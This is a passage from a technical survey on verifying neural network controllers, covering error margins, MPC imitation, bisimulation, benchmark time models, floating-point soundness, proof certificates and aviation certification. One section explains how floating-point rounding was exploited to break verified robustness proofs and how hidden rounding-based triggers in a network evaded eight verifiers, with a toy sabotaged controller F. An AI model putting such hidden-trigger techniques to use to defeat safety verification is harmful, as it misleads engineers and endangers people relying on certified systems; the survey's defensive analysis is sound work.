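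Of 34,980 simulated runs, 99.87% passed. Hertneck and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that the loop is stable and respects its limits from at least 99% of random starting states. The error exceeded η in about 45 runs, so a worst-case check would have rejected this network. The confidence level is slightly overstated because the method adds runs until the test passes, whereas Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance.

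The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC, including the computation of 1.6 million training examples.

The margin must cover the network's error and every other disturbance combined. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) subtracts the mismatch between the model and the real robot from the total margin and leaves the rest for the network's error. If wind can push the lane vehicle by 0.5 metres per step, 0.3 metres of the 0.8-metre margin remain, which is still enough for M.

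### Computing the worst-case error exactly

If the plant is linear and the objective quadratic, an engineer can replace the statistical test with a proof. A mixed-integer program can describe both the MPC controller and the ReLU network. For the MPC controller, one binary variable per limit records whether that limit holds with equality at the best plan or has no influence on the solution. The solver then searches for the state where the two controllers differ most.

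*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) applies this method to systems of two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and up to three commands. It proves that the loop converges to a neighbourhood of the resting point if the worst-case error is small enough. The loop converges to the resting point itself if the slope of the error near that point, meaning how fast the error can change with the state, is also small enough. In the lane example, M's error has a slope of 0.1 and is zero at the centre, so the vehicle follows x⁺ = 0.3x and converges to the centre.

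| Case | Neurons | Worst-case error | Allowed | Time for the error | Slope of the error | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 | 0.002 | 1.52 | 13 s | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| b | 42 | 0.007 | 1.78 | 225 s | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| c | 73 | 0.283 | 1.00 | 1,179 s | 1.49 | 0.14 |
| d | 62 | 0.009 | 0.72 | 825 s | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| e | 62 | 0.007 | 0.71 | 1,083 s | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| f | 63 | 0.031 | 0.47 | 2,126 s | 0.80 | 0.10 |

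All six networks meet the first condition and four meet the second. In simulation, the two that fail, c and f, had average costs only about 0.001% higher than the MPC controller's. The margins in the table are large for commands limited to between −1 and 1 because Fabiani and Goulart chose a setting that tolerates large errors but guarantees only very slow convergence. They also estimated some of the constants behind the margins numerically, so the certificates are not fully rigorous.

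Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, study a DC-DC power converter with two state variables, current and voltage. They designed an MPC controller that tolerates command errors of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two layers of 50 neurons to imitate it. The network's commands differ from the controller's by at most 0.073. This is within the tolerance, which proves that the network respects the limits and brings the converter close to its operating point.

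A second network imitated an ordinary MPC controller, one without a built-in margin, and differed from it by up to 0.24. Schwan and colleagues also proved the loop with this network stable, but by a different method. The lowest cost that an MPC controller can achieve from each state normally serves as the Lyapunov function for its own loop. They checked directly that this cost also falls at every step when the network is in control. They could guarantee convergence for only a very small region. An 80 MHz microcontroller evaluates this network in at most 27.5 microseconds.

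They also compared the direct check with Fabiani and Goulart's conditions on a simple plant with a position and a speed. For exact convergence, those conditions required an error below 0.001, and none of the trained networks had an error that small. The direct check succeeded even for very small networks and failed only for some with a single hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons. On the larger problems, it was also faster than computing the worst-case error, although both times grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

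### Newer approaches for nonlinear plants

For nonlinear plants, the MPC controller is usually too complicated for an exact program. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) instead derives the error bound from the spacing of the training data and the slopes of the two controllers. Suppose an engineer compares N and M every 10 centimetres. Every position is then within 5 centimetres of a comparison point, and the slopes are at most 1 and 0.9, so the difference can grow by at most 1.9 × 0.05 = 0.095 between points. Adding this to the largest difference at the points, 0.1, gives a bound of 0.195, about twice the true value. The approach needs no separate verification after training, but the amount of data it needs grows quickly with the number of state variables. With four, the same spacing takes 21⁴, or about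 194,000, points.

Their MPC controller also has to reserve room for errors that grow along its predictions. If one step can stretch a deviation by a factor of L, and a command error of ε moves the state by at most ε, the deviation after n steps can reach

ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

Without feedback, the lane plant has L = 1.2. An error of 0.1 at each step could grow to 0.74 metres in five steps, whereas with N's feedback it never exceeds 0.125. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a long horizon can leave no feasible plan.

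Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, measure closeness by cost instead of by command. In their method, the network proposes a whole sequence of commands, and a correction step makes it respect the limits. The loop settles near its resting point x\* if, for every state in the region,

cost of the network's plan − lowest possible cost ≤ η‖x − x\*‖² + β,

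where η (here a cost factor) must be small enough and β determines how closely the loop settles. This condition accepts a network whose command differs greatly from the optimal one, as long as the difference costs little.

But their algorithm bounds the extra cost only for most states, with high confidence. Wang and colleagues point out that this does not establish the closed-loop guarantee, because the theorem requires the inequality to hold at every state. Hertneck and colleagues avoid this problem by counting whole runs instead of single states.

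### The cooling towers at CERN

Engineers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, have trained a network to imitate an MPC controller that regulates cooling towers. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes a property that an earlier team checked on this network, that it can command a fan speed within a given range. One input that produces such a speed is enough to prove the property. That input is a counterexample to the claim that every input leads to a speed outside the range, so finding a counterexample is the good outcome here.

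All the properties the team checked concern the network's inputs and outputs. Checking them can reveal a network that never uses part of the fan's range, but it does not prove that the water stays at a safe temperature. To carry over a stability proof from the MPC controller, the engineers would also need a margin in that controller and a bound on the network's error. Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, does not yet address neural networks in safety systems.

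### Approximate bisimulation

The margin rule keeps the new loop inside an invariant of the old one. Approximate bisimulation compares the two loops step by step, so it also helps with requirements on where the plant is at a given time. An approximate bisimulation is a relation between the states of two systems. The outputs of related states must differ by at most δ, and whenever either system takes a step, the other must be able to take a step that leads to related states again.

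Let x be the lane vehicle's position with N and y its position with M, and call them related if |x − y| ≤ 0.125 and |y| ≤ 1. After one step the gap is

0.2x − 0.3y = 0.2(x − y) − 0.1y,

which is at most 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.125, and |0.3y| is at most 0.3. The new positions are therefore related too. If both vehicles start at the same place, they are never more than 12.5 centimetres apart. N brings the vehicle within 0.00032 metres of the centre after five steps, so M brings it within about 0.1253 metres.

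Weiming Xiang has applied the idea to compressed networks, where the relation compares the outputs of two networks for the same input and the precision is the ε of ε-equivalence. Because the relation is symmetric, an engineer can verify the small network and transfer the result to the large one by allowing for an extra ε in the output. This is useful when the large network is too slow to verify directly.

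### Reusing parts of the old proof

After a small change to the weights, some of the earlier work often remains useful even without a bound on e:

- **The certificate.** The engineer puts the new network into the loop and checks the old invariant, barrier or Lyapunov function again. With M, V(x) = x² falls to 0.09x² at each step, so the old function still works.
- **The cuts.** A branch-and-bound tool can start from the pieces that settled the old problem. A small change in the weights usually moves the points where ReLUs switch only slightly. In N and M they are identical, so the cut at 0 makes the bounds exact for both.
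- **The spare room in a bound.** Linear bounds proved |N(x) + x| ≤ 0.5, while the lane condition allowed 0.6. Any network within 0.1 of N satisfies the condition as well, and M just qualifies.
- **The reachable sets.** The tool checks that each old set still leads into the next one. These checks do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

Loose reachable sets are easier to reuse for a new controller than tight ones. In the first step, the exact sets for the original network N shrink from 1 metre to 0.2 metres on each side, but the replacement M can take the vehicle to 0.3 metres, so the check fails. The sets computed from linear bounds shrink only to 0.7 metres, so M passes, although the tool has to split the region at 0 to prove it.

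### A procedure for updates

An engineer who expects to replace a network several times can proceed as follows:

1. **Measure the margin.** Add a bounded disturbance to the command in the old proof, and increase the bound until the proof fails. Include wind, sensor errors and model errors from the start, so that the result is what remains for the network.
2. **Choose the region.** Use the whole invariant, or for a fixed horizon the reachable sets with the disturbance included.
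3. **Check ε-equivalence** over this region, with ε equal to the margin.
4. **If it holds, keep the old proof.** Otherwise, look for a less pessimistic argument or verify the new loop from the beginning.

Recorded data is a poor substitute for the region in step 2, because the old controller determined which states the data contains. N brings the vehicle within 0.2 metres of the centre after one step and keeps it there. At those positions P differs from N by at most 0.18, far below the margin of 0.8, so P would pass a test on the recorded data.

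Each updated network also needs to be compared with the network in the original proof, because small differences add up. Suppose a series of updates lowers the size of N's output weights from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.8, and so on. Each network is within 0.1 of the one before, but the ninth update produces P.

### When the margin is too small

The margin rule assumes that the error is at its largest at every state and always in the worst direction. A real network's error may reach its maximum at only one state and do little harm there, or it may even help. For example, the controller −1.2x differs from N by up to 0.2, yet brings the vehicle to the centre in one step.

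The cheapest remedy is to let the tolerance depend on the state. To keep the lane vehicle within 1 metre, the error only has to satisfy

−1 ≤ 0.2x + e(x) ≤ 1.

At x = 1, this allows any error from −1.2 to 0.8, so the new controller may steer back more strongly than N by up to 1.2 but more weakly by only up to 0.8. The inequalities are linear in x and the two outputs, so a single VNN-LIB 2.0 query can express them.

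The engineer can also apply the rule again on a smaller region. M's vehicle ends up within 0.125 metres of the centre, and there M differs from N by at most 0.0125. Applying the rule there proves that the vehicle settles within 0.016 metres of the centre, and each further round reduces this bound by a factor of eight.

A larger invariant can also help. For |x| ≤ 1.2, the margin is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, which is enough to prove the controller 0.9 − x safe. P fails for every interval because its error grows in proportion to the interval's width.

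A certificate that two networks agree on most inputs, like the one Li and colleagues compute with SimCert, is not enough to show that the loop stays safe with the new network. The new network could agree with N on 99% of the lane and differ only within a centimetre of the centre, but the vehicle controlled by N reaches that region within three steps from any start.

If the old certificate also fails for the new loop, Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding the worst-case state to the training data and training the network again. The last resort is to verify the whole loop from scratch, though for a small controller it may be quickest to do this first. In the 2026 competition, CORA settled most loops in less than seven minutes each, while Fabiani and Goulart needed 35 minutes just to compute the error of a 63-neuron network on a 2021 laptop.

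## What a "verified" result can leave out

A "verified" result means that a program has proved a statement about a mathematical model. The model fixes when the controller acts, how people and other vehicles behave, where the plant starts and how the computer rounds its numbers. Anyone deciding whether to accept the result needs to know these choices, because even a correct proof is weak evidence about a machine that differs from the model. The program that produced the proof can also contain errors.

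### The time model

In ARCH-COMP's single-pendulum benchmark, where the angle must lie between 0 and 1 radian from half a second onwards, the pendulum starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright and the network updates its torque every 0.05 seconds. The verdict on this network depends on how the model treats time:

| Time model | Tools | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous plant, command held for 0.05 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | Condition holds |
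| Continuous plant, command updated continuously | immrax | Violated |
| Plant moves in discrete steps of 0.05 s | CLIPPER and the tools compared with it | Violated |

The first two verdicts come from Sasaki and colleagues, and the third comes from *Closing the Loop*. The three are compatible because each concerns a different mathematical system. In immrax's version, a pendulum that starts at the upper corner of the starting set is still outside the permitted range after half a second. With a held command, the network gets the pendulum into range by then, but probably only just.

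The discrete version uses Euler's rule, which multiplies the current rate of change by the time step and adds the result to the state. Long steps make this inaccurate. Two controllers for the cart with a rotating weight satisfy their conditions according to all four ARCH-COMP tools, but *Closing the Loop* lists both conditions as false in discrete time with half-second steps. Euler's rule makes any frictionless oscillation grow. For a weight on a spring with the benchmark's constants, each step enlarges the swing by about 12%, so it triples over ten steps.

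The lane vehicle shows that the error can also go the other way. Suppose it moves continuously according to ẋ = 0.2x + u, and the controller N commands u = −x. If N acts only every 2.2 seconds, the three time models multiply the position by the following factors over that interval:

| Time model | Factor | Outcome from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| N acts continuously | e^(−1.76) = 0.17 | Settles at the centre |
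| Euler's rule | 1 − 0.8 × 2.2 = −0.76 | Overshoots, then settles |
| Sample-and-hold | 5 − 4e^(0.44) = −1.21 | Leaves the lane in the third interval |

A proof in either of the first two models would be correct, but the real vehicle would still leave its lane. With an interval of 0.1 seconds, all three factors are about 0.92, so the choice of model hardly matters.

A discrete-time proof also leaves out what happens between time steps. Two aircraft approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second cross a 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about half a second, so a model that checks their distance once per second can miss the whole crossing.

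The engineer should ask how often the deployed controller acts and how long it takes to turn a measurement into a command. A simple sample-and-hold model assumes that the command takes effect immediately. If the computation takes up a noticeable part of the sampling interval, the model has to include the delay.

### The people and vehicles in the model

In the VerticalCAS benchmark, the pilot can choose among several accelerations after each advisory. After "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate up or down at g/8, or not accelerate at all. After "do not climb", the pilot may accelerate downwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3. For an initial descent at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both found the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle value, but unsafe if the pilot always moves closer to the other aircraft. JuliaReach analysed only the middle choice, so its results table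 has a tick for this case and doesn't show the violation.

Even a "verified" result under the less favourable rule does not prove the benchmark's condition, which covers every choice the pilot could make. With three options at each of ten steps, the pilot could follow up to 59,049 sequences of choices. Always moving closer is only one of them, and it may not be the worst, because each acceleration also affects the next advisory.

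The condition requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the first ten seconds, but they are not due to meet until 25 seconds after the start. A proof therefore does not cover the last 15 seconds before they meet, so it does not rule out a collision. A violation means only that the aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically while they are still far apart horizontally.

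The cruise-control benchmark similarly fixes the other driver's behaviour. The car ahead receives a braking command of 2 metres per second squared, so the proof does not cover a hard emergency stop, which reaches about four times that on a dry road. It helps to ask, for every person or vehicle in the model, whether the proof covers a range of behaviour or one fixed choice, and who decided that the choice was reasonable.

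### The starting set

One competition report marks the same kind of result with a tick for one tool and a question mark for another. CORA's tick for balancing a pole on a cart has an asterisk because the proof covers a starting set with only 40% of the intended width in each dimension. JuliaReach's proofs for the quadrotor and spacecraft docking also needed smaller starting sets, but its table lists both results as unknown.

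The effect of a smaller starting set depends on the loop. The unsafe controller P takes the vehicle out of its lane in five steps from x = 1. If the starting set shrinks to 40% of its width, the vehicle stays safe for 13 steps, so a checker would correctly report a five-step condition as verified.

The full starting sets can be small too. The simple car in ARCH-COMP starts in a square with sides of 0.05, and its heading varies by only 0.01 radians. The quadrotor starts exactly level and not rotating, so a proof for the full set does not cover a quadrotor that a gust has tilted by one degree.

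A small set of verified initial states can be enough if the system enforces it. For example, the software could hand control to the network only when the measured state lies inside the set, with an allowance for sensor error. Without such a guard, the engineer needs evidence that operation always begins inside the set.

### Real numbers and floating point

Most checkers model a network as a function of real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. This rounding means that the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

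For a network that nobody has tampered with, these errors are usually tiny, but they matter when a condition barely holds. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to break robustness proofs for image classifiers by MIPVerify, a checker that is complete on paper. Their method works as follows:

1. Take an image for which MIPVerify proves robustness, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
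2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change to this image that brings the classifier closest to an error.
3. Alter that changed image at random by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, staying within the permitted changes, until the real software misclassifies it.

Jia and Rinard found such images for five ways of computing the same network's output in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. They had to find separate images for each, because each rounds differently.

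A comfortable margin protects against this attack. For the lane controller N, the true value of N(x) + x is 0 and the limit is 0.6, so an error of 10⁻⁷ changes nothing. But a margin is no protection against someone who designs the network to exploit rounding. Consider the controller

F(x) = N(x) + 2 − 2 · (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴).

In exact arithmetic the bracket equals 1, so F is the same function as N. A checker that calculates with real numbers or in 64-bit arithmetic would verify F. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the bracket equals 0 when its terms are added from left to right. The command is then too large by 2, and a vehicle at the centre of its lane is two metres to the right one step later.

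In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid triggers of this kind in a classifier of handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another responded to the order of additions, which can depend on how many images the computer processes at once. On a GPU with PyTorch, this version classified 0.11% correctly when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten at a time.

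They then ran eight verifiers on these networks, some in several configurations. One was β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN. All the verifiers detected the easiest of the three order-based triggers but missed the hardest one and the precision trigger. Missing the precision trigger is the more serious failure, because ordinary hardware activates it, whereas none of the eight tested environments activated the hardest order-based trigger.

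Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number function, from practical soundness, which concerns the values the deployed program can produce. More exact arithmetic in the checker does not provide practical soundness, because the checker would still analyse a different function from the one that runs. Interval bounds are practically sound if the deployed program always adds in the same order and the checker uses the same order, precision and rounding as the program. A small controller on a single processor may meet this requirement more easily than software on a GPU, where the order can vary from run to run. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks as an alternative, because integer arithmetic avoids these rounding problems.

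Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB at least makes the assumption explicit. Roy and colleagues explain that anyone who writes a query with the type `real` accepts that the result may be unsound for the deployed network. Such a query must use `real` throughout. A query with `float32` is about the floating-point network instead, but its answer depends on exactly how the network calculates, and the ONNX format has no formal semantics that specify this. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence, without a formula. A working group has been preparing a precise version of ONNX for safety-related systems since 2024, and Roy and colleagues report that it had announced no release date as of 2026.

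Tool descriptions can also be ambiguous. PyRAT's developers, for instance, say that it maintains "floating-point soundness". This could mean that PyRAT accounts for its own rounding errors or for those of the deployed network, so the engineer has to ask which is meant.

### Errors in the checker

Jia and Rinard note that Reluplex and MIPVerify have occasionally given wrong results on large benchmarks. More recent tools also make mistakes. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT gave conflicting answers on adaptive cruise control, so at least one of them was wrong.

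The competition cannot count all such errors because, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. A counterexample can settle a disagreement, but if every tool wrongly reports a proof, the error goes unnoticed. The 150-point penalty discourages guessing, but a tool would still gain points by guessing if more than 93.75% of its guesses were right.

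Some benchmarks are better than others at exposing verifier errors. The vision transformer benchmark mostly excludes problems with known counterexamples, so an unsound tool could do well on it. SoundnessBench was designed to test whether verifiers are sound.

A "verified" verdict can come from a method that isn't designed to be sound, yet look the same as a proof in a table of results. SobolBox, which came seventh in 2025, samples inputs and refines the most extreme outputs it finds. Its developer describes its "unsat" answers, which correspond to "verified", as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV is normally sound, but for large networks it can switch to a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees.

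A violation comes with its own evidence, since anyone can run the network on the counterexample. A proof certificate provides comparable evidence for a "verified" verdict. It records why each case of the proof is impossible, in enough detail for a simple program to confirm it. For the lane condition, one part of a certificate would rule out N(x) + x > 0.6 for x ≥ 0:

1. In this case the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0.
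2. The output weights are −1 and 1, so N(x) = −x.
3. Adding x gives N(x) + x = 0, so the query requires 0 > 0.6, which is false.

The certificate needs similar parts for the case x ≤ 0 and for the lower limit of −0.6. In a larger network, each case contains many inequalities, and the certificate lists a multiplier for each one so that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction. Finding the multipliers can take hours, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a short program can do exactly with fractions. The engineer then has to trust this program instead of the much larger verifier. Imandra's verified checker for Marabou's proofs is one such program.

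A certificate proves only the answer to its own query. If the query models the network in real arithmetic, the certificate does not cover rounding errors in the floating-point implementation. A certificate for a query with the wrong input region is correct but useless. The query must also have an exact meaning, which version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format did not provide.

If the tool can't produce a certificate, a second tool can provide weaker confirmation, as long as it doesn't share the first tool's errors. For example, α,β-CROWN and CROWN-Reach both use the auto_LiRPA library to bound networks, so a bug in that library could affect both. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than agreement between α,β-CROWN and a tool with separate code.

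### Controllers that use cameras

When a network receives distances and speeds, a condition can describe its inputs with a few limits. But nobody can write a formula for camera images that includes every realistic image and excludes the rest. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual substitute, a small region around each training image. A proof over these regions does not cover an image that differs noticeably from every training image.

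Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. Engineers often train it as a conditional generative adversarial network. The generator receives the plant's state s and a few extra numbers z, called latent variables, and learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The latent variables account for everything that varies in the image while the state stays the same. The controller's command becomes

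u = N(G(s, z)),

where G is the generator. G and N together form one network with only a handful of inputs, and a checker can examine it for all states and latent values in given ranges.

Cai, Fan and Bak extended this method in 2025 and applied it to an aircraft that taxis using a camera and to a car's emergency braking. They joined the plant's equations to the two networks and chained several control steps into one large network. This keeps the dependence between steps, as symbolic reachability does. A VNN-COMP benchmark uses a similar taxiing controller. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark's combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8.

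The proof covers the images that the generator produces for those latent values. It includes glare, rain or another aircraft on the taxiway only if the generator can produce them. With two latent variables, the images for a given position form at most a two-dimensional surface in a space that has one dimension per pixel. A real photograph almost never lies exactly on this surface, so strictly speaking the proof covers hardly any real photographs.

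An engineer can narrow this gap by proving that the result still holds when every pixel of a generated image changes by up to δ. This proof takes a lot of computation because every pixel becomes an input again. The engineer can then use recorded images held out of training to estimate statistically how often a real image lies within δ of a generated one.

What the generator has been compared with also matters. In VNN-COMP's cGAN benchmark, the generator generates an image of a car at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the condition requires the two distances to be close. Both networks were trained on the same kind of data, so the two distances can be close even if both networks are wrong about a real road.

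### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation has the most developed guidance on these questions, but as of early December 2026 its main standard for machine learning is not finished. SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing it together, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. It also lists a separate analysis of gaps concerning reinforcement learning, due in June 2027, so engineers who train controllers by reinforcement learning may have to wait longer for guidance.

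The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance for Level 1 applications, which assist a person, and Level 2 applications, which work together with a person. A collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot could fall within these levels, but a network that flies an aircraft without a pilot's involvement goes beyond them. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's special condition *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* cites the first issue of the paper as usable guidance.

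EASA is now turning its guidance into formal rules. On 10 November 2025, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and covers the same two levels. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to specific areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025).

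EASA has also studied formal methods in ForMuLA, a joint project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. The project examined them as part of "learning assurance", EASA's term for evidence that the development of a trained model was sound. According to slides by Collins Aerospace (2023), the company proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for several key certification objectives, and EASA validated the proposal. A manufacturer can therefore expect EASA to consider a proof as evidence for those objectives, which is less than approving the whole system.

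The project's example was a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part, the same task as in VNN-COMP's Collins RUL benchmark. All of that benchmark's conditions concern the network's inputs and outputs, and the estimate is used for maintenance, not control, so the example is a weak precedent for a closed-loop proof. A later EASA project on machine-learning approval used an example closer to control, drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu.

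In the United States, Paul, Prince and colleagues studied a different approach for the Federal Aviation Administration, using a system that helps align an aircraft with the runway as their example. The approach is based on the Overarching Properties, which require developers to show that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system implements it, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. A proof about a network mainly supports the second property. The third needs separate evidence because a network can contain hidden triggers like those described by Szász and colleagues. This research does not commit the agency to accepting such an argument.

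A developer who wants to rely on a proof should therefore agree beforehand with the authority on which objective the proof will support and what other evidence is needed.

### A checklist for accepting a result

The right-hand column gives grounds for rejecting a result, or for accepting only a narrower claim.

| Question | Reject or narrow the claim if |
|---|---|
| Which network did the tool check? | The file differs from the deployed one |
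| What exactly did the query state? | A deliberately faulty network also passes |
| When does the controller act? | The real interval or delay lies outside the model |
| What can people and other vehicles do? | The model fixes a choice that they make freely |
| Where can the plant start? | The network can take control outside the verified set |
| How long does the guarantee last? | The task continues beyond the horizon |
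| Which arithmetic does the proof cover? | The margin is close to the rounding error, or an untrusted supplier provided the network and the proof covers only real numbers |
| Is the method sound? | The guarantee is statistical but the claim is absolute |
| Who can confirm the verdict? | There is neither a certificate nor a second tool with separate code |
| Which images does the proof cover? | The claim concerns real images but the proof covers only generated ones |
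| Which certification objective does the proof support? | The authority has not agreed to accept it as evidence |
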